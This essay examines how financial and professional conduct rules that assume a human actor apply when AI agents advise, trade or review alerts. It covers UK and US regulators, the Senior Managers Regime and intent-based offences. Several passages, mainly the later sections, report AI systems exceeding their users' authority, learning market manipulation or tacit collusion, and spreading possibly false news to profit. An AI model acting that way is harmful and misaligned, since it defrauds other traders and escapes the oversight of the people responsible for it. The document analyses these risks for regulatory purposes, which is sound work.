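# Financial and professional conduct rules that assume a human actor, and what happens when an AI agent does the regulated act

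## How conduct rules describe the person they bind

Conduct rules govern how people and firms behave when they do work that can badly hurt those who rely on it, such as advising on investments, trading on an exchange, auditing accounts or practising law. They cover what a bank's adviser may recommend to a customer or how its traders may enter orders, whereas capital rules fix how much of its own money the bank must hold. The people who drafted most conduct rules had in mind a human with a reputation, an education and reasons for acting. AI systems now perform some of the same acts, and whether a rule still works when they do depends heavily on how its text describes the person it binds.

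Some conduct rules are set by legislatures in statutes, such as the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which still governs most stock trading, and the UK Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the US and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in the UK fill in the detail under powers that such statutes give them. Professional and industry bodies add more rules. The Solicitors Regulation Authority sets standards for solicitors in England and Wales, and FINRA, a private body under the SEC's oversight, writes and enforces much of the rulebook for American brokerages. If a rule fits AI badly, its source affects how hard it is to change. The FCA can amend its own handbook after a consultation, but amending a statute usually takes another statute.

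Some conduct rules bind the firm and others bind the individuals who work in it. In the FCA's handbook, the principles for businesses begin, "A firm must conduct its business with integrity," and the code for individual staff begins, "You must act with integrity." A dishonest adviser breaks the rule for individuals and may also put the firm in breach of its own. If software takes over the adviser's job, the rule for firms still binds the firm, but the rule for individuals no longer applies to anyone, at least for the conversation with the customer.

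### Persons, companies and agents

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties in law, so it can own property, sign contracts and pay fines. In British statutes the word "person" normally covers both, under the Interpretation Act 1978, so a drafter who means only humans has to write "individual" or "natural person". AI systems are currently neither, so a court cannot fine one or order it to compensate anybody.

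Companies posed a similar difficulty long before software did, because a company has no mind and cannot sit an exam. Courts deal with the missing mind through attribution, the legal rules that decide whose acts and state of mind count as the company's own. Regulators deal with much of the rest by checking the humans who run the business. Both methods need a human reasonably close to the act, but a company can act through an AI agent without one.

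An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions (placing orders, moving money, sending advice) towards a goal without a human directing each step. The term can be confusing because an agent in the ordinary legal sense is a person with authority to act for someone else, a distinction Ruppert draws in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review that the FCA's board commissioned, notes that people now also apply the label to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy. According to Mills, a genuine agent works out how to do a task, picks its own tools and judges when it needs to ask a person.

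Mills sorts AI systems by what they leave for the human to do. The resulting autonomy spectrum has five human roles:

| The human's role | How the work divides | Mills's example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human does the task and uses AI as a tool | AI summarises the terms of a product |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | AI compares savings products while the user refines the search |
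| Consultant | AI leads and the human gives guidance | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| Approver | AI prepares or starts actions and the human signs off key steps | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval |
| Observer | AI acts continuously within set limits and the human monitors results | AI carries out actions and logs them for review |

The step from approver to observer probably matters most for conduct rules. An approver is a human in the loop who must review or authorise what the system does, so a regulator can ask what that person knew and whether they checked properly. An observer sets limits in advance and reads the log afterwards, so there is no human decision at the moment of the act for the regulator to examine.

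### What agents do in finance today

Most agents inside firms are still pilots or do narrow jobs. Mills's review, published in July, reports that more than half of the firms in an industry survey were piloting or deploying agents, which had been almost absent from such surveys two years earlier. Most of those deployments had a limited scope and a human overseeing them. In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator now describes firms as moving from experiments to deployment.

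*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms in the US have told the regulator they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure covers every use of generative AI, so the share running agents is presumably smaller. Ruppert lists six kinds of agent that brokerages have begun to explore: those that talk to customers, write software, detect fraud, automate office processes, watch for market abuse and money laundering, or execute trades. According to Almazora, FINRA's suggested safeguards include giving agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, which would rule out trade execution agents at any brokerage that fully adopted it.

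Retail customers are less hesitant to use agents. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its platform for trading and credit card purchases (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that in September the broker also offered ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The customer types an instruction in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock or run a strategy overnight. The agent gets a dedicated account, and the customer can cap its trades. The customer can also choose whether to approve each transaction or only observe.

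By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their own agents, and Roberts puts agent transactions across the platform at nearly 30 million a day. That is about 200 a day per account, which suggests that the figure includes more than completed trades. The chief executive of another broker, ThinkMarkets, told Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, that most customers who connect an AI model still use it for research and analysis, though trading through it is growing.

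Other firms allow AI agents different degrees of access. Coinbase has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from customers' accounts since June, within limits the customer sets, and the German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Charles Schwab is more cautious and blocks agents that try to log in to accounts on clients' behalf, according to Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026). It is also testing its own connection, which starts with a single AI model and bars that model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

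Which conduct rules apply depends heavily on who runs the agent. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for what their agents do, and Roberts reports the company's view that hosting agents is not financial advice. If that view holds, many conduct rules would not apply, because they bind firms and their staff. A person investing their own savings generally needs no licence and owes no duty to a client. Rules against market manipulation would still apply, since they bind anyone who trades.

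Conduct rules are harder to apply to an agent that a regulated firm runs itself. Suppose a brokerage's agent questions a new client about income, goals and tolerance for losses, and then recommends a fund. It places orders on exchanges for this client and others, and cancels some before they trade. It also reviews alerts from the firm's monitoring software and decides which ones look like money laundering. In a traditional brokerage, an adviser, a trader and a compliance analyst would divide this work, and each would be subject to different rules. The humans at this firm set the agent's limits and read its logs, which makes them observers in Mills's terms. A real firm would probably run several agents, but that changes little about how the rules apply.

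### Five ways a rule can assume a human

A rule has a human presupposition if it only makes sense, or only has effect, when the actor is a human being. In the plainest cases, the rule's wording specifies a human. SEC Rule 15b7-1, for example, forbids a brokerage from carrying out trades unless "any natural person associated with such broker or dealer" who takes part in them has met the industry's qualification standards. The term "natural person" cannot be interpreted to include software.

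Other rules require a mental state. In 2010 Congress banned spoofing on US futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The brokerage agent cancels orders all day, as honest human traders do. The trader's intent when entering the order separates lawful cancelling from spoofing, and it is far from obvious what would count as intent in the agent's case. Securities fraud raises the same difficulty because US law requires scienter, a guilty state of mind that covers intent and, in most courts, recklessness.

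A fit-and-proper test checks a person's honesty, competence and financial soundness before they may hold a regulated role, and it assumes they have a life history. The FCA's criteria include "whether the person has been convicted of any criminal offence", along with past dismissals, disciplinary findings and unpaid debts. Nobody could have prosecuted the brokerage agent, sacked it or lent it money, so its clean record on these criteria is not evidence that it is fit for the role.

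Competence rules tend to assume that a person learns the job and takes an exam. Under the FCA's training rules, a firm may not assess a retail investment adviser as competent until the adviser has demonstrated the necessary competence and attained "each module of an appropriate qualification". A current AI model might well answer the exam questions. But an exam tests only a sample of what a candidate knows, and examiners rely on experience of how humans who can answer those questions go on to do the rest of the job.

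Regulators also count on people wanting to avoid punishment, an assumption behind many conduct rules whose wording would otherwise suit a machine. Under section 32 of the Securities Exchange Act, a person who wilfully breaks the Act can be "imprisoned not more than 20 years". Congress saw that prison would not work on companies, so it set a maximum fine of $25 million for offenders "other than a natural person", against $5 million for a human. It set no penalty for software, which has neither liberty nor money to lose.

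Some of these assumptions are easier to remove than others. A legislature could quickly delete the word "natural" from "natural person", but redrafting alone would not settle what intent means for software or produce a penalty that changes how an agent behaves.

Other assumptions lie in how people apply the rules and appear nowhere in the text. Ruppert observes that AI agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, and may lack the transparency and predictability that "traditional supervisory and governance practices assume". A manager who checks a sample of an adviser's files assumes, for instance, that the adviser would have mentioned it if a client had seemed confused, and nobody needed to write that into the supervision rules.

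### What can happen to a rule when an agent acts

The way to test a conduct rule is to put an agent in the human's place, leave the text as it stands, and work out what follows. There are four possible outcomes, and the brokerage agent can produce all of them:

- The rule may apply unchanged. The SEC requires a brokerage to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends an investment. That duty binds the firm itself, so it covers a fund that the agent recommends just as it covers one that an adviser recommends.
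- The rule may fall on another person. If the agent wrongly dismisses hundreds of money-laundering alerts, a UK regulator cannot discipline it. The regulator can ask whether the senior manager responsible for that area took reasonable steps to prevent the failure.
- The rule may become impossible to breach. Suppose the agent enters and cancels futures orders in a pattern that misleads other traders, and no human at the firm intended or foresaw it. If spoofing requires intent and the law recognises none in software, other traders have lost money and nobody has committed the offence.
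- The rule may become impossible to satisfy. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require a firm to appoint "an individual" as its nominated officer, who receives the staff's suspicions and decides whether to report them. However good the agent is at reviewing alerts, a firm that gave it this post would have left the post vacant.

One act can have several of these results at once. When an AI agent recommends a fund, the firm still owes its duty to the customer, but a rule about the individual adviser's honesty may not apply to anyone.

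Small differences in drafting can also decide whether a rule exempts an agent or bars it. If an exam requirement reads *no individual may advise clients without passing the exam*, an agent may advise without passing it, because an agent is not an individual. If it reads *only an individual who has passed the exam may advise clients*, an agent may not advise at all. Both wordings have the same effect on human advisers, so a drafter thinking only of humans had no reason to prefer either.

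Rule 15b7-1 is closer to the permissive version. Read literally, it doesn't require a brokerage to ensure that anyone is qualified if no natural person takes part in a trade. A regulator could reply that the people who configured or supervise the agent do take part in its trades, so they need the qualifications even if none of them knew about the trade until it was done.

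## The view that existing rules already reach the firm and its managers

The main financial regulators in the UK and the US think their conduct rules can cover AI agents largely as they stand. A brokerage needs authorisation to deal with the public, and authorisation makes it responsible for how it runs its business. If it gives an AI agent a job that an employee used to do, it is still responsible for how that job is done. On this view, regulators need to enforce the existing rules and explain how they apply to agents, but they need few new ones.

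### One rule for every tool

A technology-neutral rule describes an act or a result without specifying the means, as the SEC's best-interest duty does. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing frameworks. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that it would not "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to the law firm BCLP. FINRA took a similar position in a 2024 notice on generative AI.

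This approach is older than current AI systems. In 2001 FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, told brokerages that software could make a recommendation. If a program analyzed a customer's online activity and sent suggestions to buy particular shares, the suitability rule applied, even though no employee had picked the shares.

Regulators have also punished firms for what their software did. In 2021 FINRA ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million for a range of failings. One involved programs, known inside the company as "option account approval bots", that decided which customers could trade options. They often approved people who had given inconsistent or illogical information, and the firm's managers did little to oversee the bots. FINRA did not have to ask what the bots intended, because the firm had a duty to check customers before approving them and had done it badly.

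Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a firm that contracts out an important function "remains fully responsible" for its regulatory obligations, and its senior staff cannot pass their own responsibility to the supplier. Albu reports that the FCA's November statement applies the same principle to AI systems, whether the firm builds or buys them.

It makes sense to hold the firm responsible because it decides whether to use an agent, sets the agent's limits, earns the fees and has money to compensate customers. If its duties shrank whenever software replaced an employee, the firm would have an incentive to automate the work most likely to get it into trouble. Technology-neutral rules also stay relevant for longer. Mills notes that developers released more than 20 frontier models while the review was under way, and a rule written for any one of them would probably have been out of date before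 the FCA finished consulting on it.

### How the Senior Managers Regime reaches a person

A fine on a firm falls mainly on its shareholders, and managers may come to treat fines as a cost of doing business. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament wanted regulators to be able to hold individual bankers to account too. The resulting Senior Managers Regime started with banks in 2016, and the regulators later extended it to insurers and most other authorised firms. Mills argues that this personal accountability could be especially useful in an AI race, when a firm might otherwise pursue growth whatever the consequences and budget for the penalties.

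The regime works in stages:

1. The firm puts a senior manager in charge of each key area of its business. That person needs a regulator's approval before starting.
2. The firm files a statement of responsibilities, a document setting out what the manager is responsible for.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can use the statement to find out whose area the breach was in.
4. The regulator can then fine, suspend or publicly censure that manager under the statutory duty of responsibility, in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act.

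If the brokerage's agent wrongly dismisses hundreds of money-laundering alerts, the FCA can discipline the manager under section 66A only by proving that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement, such as the requirement to have adequate controls against money laundering
- the person was a senior manager at the time, and was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred
- the person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to avoid the breach.

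The main strength of the UK mechanism is that the FCA does not have to prove that the manager knew about any particular alert, or that anybody meant to ignore one. The FCA examines how a human further up the firm managed, so it never has to treat the agent as a person.

The burden of proof is on the regulator. Parliament originally legislated to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it replaced that provision in 2016. The change probably matters more in cases involving agents than in those involving human staff. If nobody can work out why an agent dismissed the alerts, a manager who had to prove their own diligence might well lose. Under the present law, the FCA must show what a reasonable manager would have done differently, while firms have little settled practice for managing agents.

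Under the FCA's guidance, the factors it considers in judging this include what the manager knew or should have known at the time, whether they kept themselves informed, and whether they delegated sensibly and supervised the person they delegated to. Separately, the FCA's conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business "is controlled effectively". A manager can break that rule even if the firm has not broken any rule.

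The regulators have said clearly that these rules cover AI. Rusu said the FCA would use the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA's David Geale said individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes consumers, according to a Treasury Committee report quoted in Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026).

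It is less clear which individual that would be. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, told the committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention at many firms to turn to the chief operations function, because that post normally covers technology. But a head of operations may have little say in what an agent recommends to customers, and smaller firms often have no such post. A firm can address this by including AI in its statements of responsibilities, though several managers may still share control of a single agent.

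### Supervision under FINRA's rules

The US has no close equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime for brokerages. It relies more on the firm's duty to supervise, which FINRA sets out in Rule 3110. Each brokerage must have a system to supervise "the activities of each associated person", and the system must be reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm has final responsibility for supervision.

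Rule 3110 requires a brokerage to supervise its associated persons, who are, roughly, the people who work in its securities business. An AI agent is not an associated person, but the rule also requires written procedures to supervise "the types of business in which it engages". An agent's trades are part of that business, so the brokerage must supervise them even when the agent trades alone. Under those procedures, a registered principal (a manager with a further qualification) must review the firm's transactions and record the review in writing. The principal can do this after the trade, so the rule is compatible with a human who only observes.

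The federal statute is harder to apply to AI agents. Section 15(b) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC punish a brokerage or a manager for failing reasonably to supervise "another person who commits such a violation". If an agent places an unlawful order and no human at the firm has broken the law, there may be no such person. The SEC would then need to show that the brokerage itself broke a rule. Section 66A in the UK avoids this problem because it depends on a breach by the firm, and Rule 3110 avoids it because an inadequate supervisory system is itself a breach.

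FINRA's annual oversight reports, which tell brokerages what concerns its examiners, now treat AI agents as a separate risk. In the December 2025 report, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority their user intended, and that their many-step reasoning may be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to log an agent's decisions and how to restrict what it can do.

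Almazora describes the latest report's suggestion that firms keep agents out of trading systems. The suggestion does not change FINRA's rules, but it is slightly at odds with technology neutrality, since FINRA would almost certainly not advise a brokerage to keep its qualified traders off the trading system. A neutral rule can require much stricter controls for one kind of worker than for another, and the practical effect of this suggestion may be close to a temporary ban.

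### What the Mills Review found

The Mills Review is the fullest official examination of the supervisors' view. It drew on 140 written submissions and on meetings and roundtables with industry, academics, consumer groups and other regulators. Mills concludes that the UK framework is sound and needs adapting rather than replacing. No firm argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime, but firms wanted to know how to comply with it as they automate more.

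That agreement is limited evidence, because firms may have their own reasons to prefer the present regime. They know it, it requires the regulator to prove that a manager acted unreasonably, and asking Parliament to reopen it might lead to something stricter. The submissions do show that the industry isn't using AI as an excuse to escape personal accountability, but they can't show that the regime will work when agents do most of the work.

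On that point Mills is more cautious. The review takes five parts of the framework and rates each one at the five levels of the autonomy spectrum:

| Part of the framework | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point |
| Consumer Duty | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point |
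| Boundary between advice and guidance | Operates effectively | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Pressure point | Potential regulatory arbitrage |
| Regulatory perimeter | Operates effectively | Increasing complexity | Emerging pressure point | Pressure point | Potential regulatory framework mismatch |
| Operational resilience | Increasing complexity | Increasing complexity | Increasing complexity | Pressure point | Potential system-level failure mode |

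The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep important services running when something fails. It comes under strain even at the lowest level because so many firms depend on the same few technology providers.

Mills sees little difficulty for senior managers while AI recommends and a human decides, provided the human really challenges the AI's output. When the human only approves, accountability stays clear but oversight gets harder. When the human only observes, managers will probably struggle to produce evidence of "meaningful human control". The review describes accountability at that level as still clear but "harder to exercise", which is slightly odd. The regulator would know who was named on the statement of responsibilities but might not be able to say what that person should have done.

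Mills also acknowledges in the review that the framework was designed for financial services with "decisions made by people, approved by people", and with clear lines of accountability to named individuals, and that "AI changes this". The law firm Freshfields (2026) highlights the review's acceptance that several regimes will come under growing pressure once AI can act for firms and consumers.

Most UK firms have not yet reached the difficult cases in the table. A Bank of England and FCA survey published in October found that 80% of the 105 firms that answered its detailed questions had deployed agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. Another 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 46% had agents that act within predefined rules. Some of that last group may already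 have observers in Mills's sense, though probably for narrow tasks. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes.

So the favourable ratings describe situations that firms know well, while the ratings for approver and observer are largely forecasts, which could prove too pessimistic. Mills notes that future models may be less opaque and that better testing tools could help managers take reasonable steps. But the supervisors' case is strongest where humans still make the decisions, and the survey provides almost no evidence about what happens when they don't.

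### What counts as a reasonable step

Most critics in the UK accept that senior managers should answer for AI, but object that the FCA has told managers they are responsible without telling them what to do. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported in January that legal experts wanted the FCA to close gaps in its rules that could leave managers liable for AI failings. In the same month, the Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. Some firms had held back from deploying third-party AI tools because they were unsure who would be accountable, according to a joint blog by the FCA and the data protection regulator, cited by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

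The FCA published its main answer on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its dealings with industry and the schemes in which firms test AI with its support. The examples cover three areas, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing republished as LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026): the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) reports that the FCA identifies such "overreliance" as a risk. The Latham & Watkins briefing advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and to keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

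In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the firm, says the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers nonetheless expect the FCA to crack down on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

The FCA's 24 November statement on agents was somewhat more specific. Albu reports that firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. Managers can act on these requirements. If the brokerage's head of compliance could not say which alerts the agent may close by itself, or how quickly staff could stop it, the FCA would have an obvious first issue to investigate.

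The FCA prefers to give firms flexibility rather than more detailed standards because what is reasonable depends on the firm and the task. This is a fair argument, since an agent that summarises account terms needs far less control than one that moves money. Managers given a detailed checklist would also be tempted to complete it and look no further. But section 66A can end a person's career, and people facing that penalty have a stronger claim than companies to know the standard in advance. Published decisions about real cases involving managers and agents would help more than further lists of principles, but the FCA can't publish any until something has gone wrong.

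A deeper disagreement concerns delegation. In *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, the consultants Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. The head of a trading desk doesn't place each order, and nobody thinks this makes the regime unworkable.

But when managers delegate to staff, they delegate to people who are bound by rules themselves. A trader has a personal duty to act with integrity and can lose their job and reputation. The FCA's conduct rules reflect this by requiring a senior manager to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and then to oversee that person's work. An AI agent is not a person, so one could conclude either that a manager may not delegate a responsibility to it, or that using it isn't delegation because the manager is still doing the work, with a tool. Supervisors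 seem to favour the second reading. It keeps the manager responsible, but it also leaves the manager as the only individual whom the conduct rules bind for work that a team used to share.

The duty of responsibility also applies only when the firm has breached a rule, so any gap in that rule limits the duty too. If an offence requires intent and nobody at the firm had any, there may be no breach for a senior manager to have prevented. The rules on effective control would still apply, but the FCA could use them only to bring a case for poor management, not for market abuse.

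### A model that its supplier changes every week

The supervisors' view is harder to apply when a firm does not control its own agent. Suppose the brokerage's agent runs on a model from an outside supplier that releases a new version every week. The manager approved the agent in March after three weeks of testing, but the supplier had replaced the tested version before the tests were finished. In June an update makes the agent more willing to recommend risky funds, and customers lose money before anyone notices.

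Existing law handles the firm's position well enough, because the brokerage made the unsuitable recommendations and can't blame the supplier when it faces the FCA. The manager's position depends on what they did about the updates. A British case about ordinary software gives some guidance. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. A sister company had built the platform with the help of dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised the supplier properly, even though he hadn't written the software.

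By analogy, the brokerage's manager should have found out how often the model would change and arranged for somebody to check each change. The firm could keep the agent on one version, or run a short set of standard tests on each new version before customers use it. It could also track the agent's recommendations every day and switch it off if they drift. Mills accepts that testing a model once, at approval, does not work well for models that change, and calls for continuous monitoring. DIGIT reports that in the October survey, 94% of those answering the detailed questions had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported continuing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

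A supplier may refuse to freeze a version of its model or to explain what changed. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the survey rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, and 34% of respondents complained of limited transparency into external systems. A small brokerage has little power to negotiate with a leading AI company. Supervisors can reply that if the firm cannot get adequate assurance, the reasonable step is not to use the model for that job. That answer is coherent and probably right for high-stakes work, but it means a neutral rule could keep smaller firms from using agents that a large bank, with better contract terms, could use lawfully.

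The manager may also have taken every reasonable step without stopping the update. The firm would then pay, no individual would be at fault, and the company that changed the model would answer to the firm under their contract, if at all. Mills describes this risk as a gap between the outcome of an AI decision and the regulator's ability to identify who was responsible for it in practice.

The UK has one way to reach suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a technology provider as a critical third party, which brings the services it provides to the financial sector under the regulators' oversight. But it can designate only providers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A change that made one brokerage's agent give worse advice would fall well short of that. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen the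 power.

### When there is no regulated firm behind the act

The supervisors' argument so far depends on there being an authorised firm. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that don't. In the UK, whether a business falls inside it depends mainly on what the business does. A business crosses the perimeter by carrying on a specified activity, such as advising on or arranging deals in investments, in relation to a specified product and "by way of business". Doing this without authorisation is a crime, whatever sort of company does it.

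General-purpose chatbots are hard to place on either side of that line. Mills reports that around 26% of UK adults in the review's consumer research trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress. A human adviser who tells someone with £20,000 in savings which fund to buy would normally need authorisation. A chatbot can give much the same answer, but its provider may argue that it sells a general tool, with a warning attached, and isn't in the business of investment advice.

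The law may be less favourable to the provider than that reply assumes. For most authorised firms, UK law limits regulated investment advice to personal recommendations. The definition for unauthorised businesses is broader and can cover advice on the merits of buying a particular investment, even if it takes no account of the customer's circumstances. In the US, a business that advises others about securities for compensation generally has to register as an investment adviser. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal advice are exempt, but advice from a chatbot that asks about the user's debts and pension plans is hard to describe as impersonal. Neither country's definition was written with chatbots in mind, and how each applies to them remains unsettled.

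Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA's warning in November that AI can "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Albu reports the FCA's position that a company does not escape authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and that the FCA will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an app that only presents financial information may need authorisation once its developer adds the ability to arrange a loan or make a payment. The FCA plans to bring technology companies, financial firms and policymakers together in an "Agentic Policy Sprint".

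This shows that technology neutrality stops an authorised firm from using AI to escape its duties, and stops an AI company from claiming that software can't give advice. But it doesn't extend regulation to activities that Parliament left outside the perimeter. Mills therefore recommended a review of general-purpose models outside the perimeter, to finish within three to six months of the July report. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the perimeter review to go ahead while the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty stay as they are. Regulated firms complained to Mills that the rules stop them from offering the kind of personalised help that unregulated AI platforms already give.

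Extending the regulatory perimeter to chatbot providers would still not cover customers who run their own agents. Suppose a Robinhood customer connects an agent, tells it to trade overnight and wakes up to a large loss. The customer needed no licence, and Robinhood recommended nothing, so its best-interest duty doesn't apply. The model's developer may not know the agent was trading. Robinhood's position that the customer is solely responsible fits this analysis fairly well.

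Supervisors can still do a lot through the broker. Under the SEC's market access rule, a brokerage that sends orders to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits, even when the orders come from customers. Those controls work on an agent's orders as they do on a human's. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers' agents. According to Albu, firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments on its instructions. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator also wants agents to have clear limits. The FCA's advice to consumers describes the choice between approving each transaction and letting an agent operate within limits set in advance.

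These measures protect the market and the customer's account better than they protect the customer from bad decisions. An agent could make hundreds of poor trades within its limits and still pass all the broker's checks. A supervisor might reply that people have always been free to trade badly with their own money, which is reasonable when the customer chose each trade but less convincing when the customer typed one sentence into an app and had no realistic way to judge the agent's strategy.

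In June 2026, House Democrats wrote to the SEC about trading agents, within five weeks of Robinhood opening its platform to them. If the SEC wanted to act under existing rules, its best target would probably be the ready-made agents that Robinhood has offered since September, because the broker supplies both the agent and the account. Both US regulators have long judged whether a communication is a recommendation by its content and how the firm presents it, so Robinhood's view that hosting agents isn't advice would not settle the matter. An agent that the customer built or chose elsewhere would be much harder to reach, because no firm that the SEC regulates would have had any part in its decisions.

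## The view that liability should stop depending on a state of mind

The supervisors' approach leaves a gap when an offence requires intent and nobody at the firm had any. Several legal scholars, writing mainly about trading, want to close it by judging an AI system's conduct by its effects or against an objective standard, though they agree much less about the solution than about the problem.

Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, sorts most of US securities regulation into three standards. Under an intent standard, the authorities must show that somebody meant to deceive or disrupt, or was reckless about it. Under a negligence standard, they must show that the firm took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, they need only show that the harm or the prohibited result occurred. A brokerage whose agent misleads other traders by accident is liable under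 strict liability but not under an intent standard, and it may not be liable under a negligence standard if it tested and watched the agent properly.

### What intent does in a rule

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, gives the most detailed account of how rules that depend on intent fail. A neural network spreads each decision across thousands of artificial neurons, so its makers may be unable to predict what it will do or explain it afterwards. For some systems, an expert can roughly rank the inputs by importance, but that ranking doesn't reveal a strategy, let alone a human purpose behind it.

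Some rules define a wrong by the result a person was trying to bring about, which Bathaee calls effect intent. Market manipulation is the main financial example. Bathaee imagines a trading program with access to a Twitter account and profit as its only goal. It learns to retweet news, some of it allegedly false, before and after its trades, and it makes money when a share crashes. The designer planned none of this. With older trading software, a prosecutor could ask the programmer what the code was for, but no line of this program's code contains the strategy.

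Other rules depend on a person's reasons ("basis intent"). A bank might use AI to value the homes behind a mortgage-backed security. US law treats a valuation as an opinion, and a bank is generally not liable for a wrong opinion it sincerely held, unless it misled investors about the basis for that opinion. The bank can say that it tested the model and believed the results. An investor who suspects that the model gave too little weight to the size of the houses would have no way to prove it.

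Gatekeeping intent decides whether a claim can go ahead. In Bathaee's example, someone who challenges a criminal sentence as racially discriminatory under the US Constitution needs evidence that the discrimination was deliberate, but a judge who follows a biased AI tool has no such purpose. The case may therefore end before an expert can examine the tool. Investors who sue for securities fraud face a similar barrier, because since 1995 their complaint has had to set out facts that strongly suggest scienter, usually before they can demand the firm's documents.

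This distinction affects how big a reform needs to be. Taking intent out of the definition of an offence makes more conduct unlawful. Removing it as a gate only lets claimants examine the system, and they may still have to prove intent at trial. The gate mostly obstructs private claimants, because the SEC can demand a firm's records before it brings a case. Having to prove effect intent obstructs the SEC too.

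### Misconduct that nobody planned

Bathaee's trading program was imaginary, but Azzutti and Stiehl argue that the danger is practical in their paper *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, a summary of a 2021 article they wrote with Wolf-Georg Ringe. A program that learns by trial and error may discover old or new forms of market abuse without being told to. It may also learn tacit collusion, in which competing programs keep prices favourable to themselves without an agreement. Rauterberg (2025) reports in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that simulated programs told only to maximise profit have since learned to push a financial benchmark in their own favour.

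Yadav identifies a gap that existed before trading programs could learn much. In her account, automation makes familiar manipulation easier to prove, because software leaves a record of every order and investigators can read the code. The gap is in disruptive tactics that serve a legitimate strategy. A program may send and cancel huge batches of orders, making it harder for everyone else to trade, when its owner only wants the best price. If half the market does the same, a regulator will struggle to call it deception, so a firm that does want to disrupt the market has a reason to choose methods that are already common.

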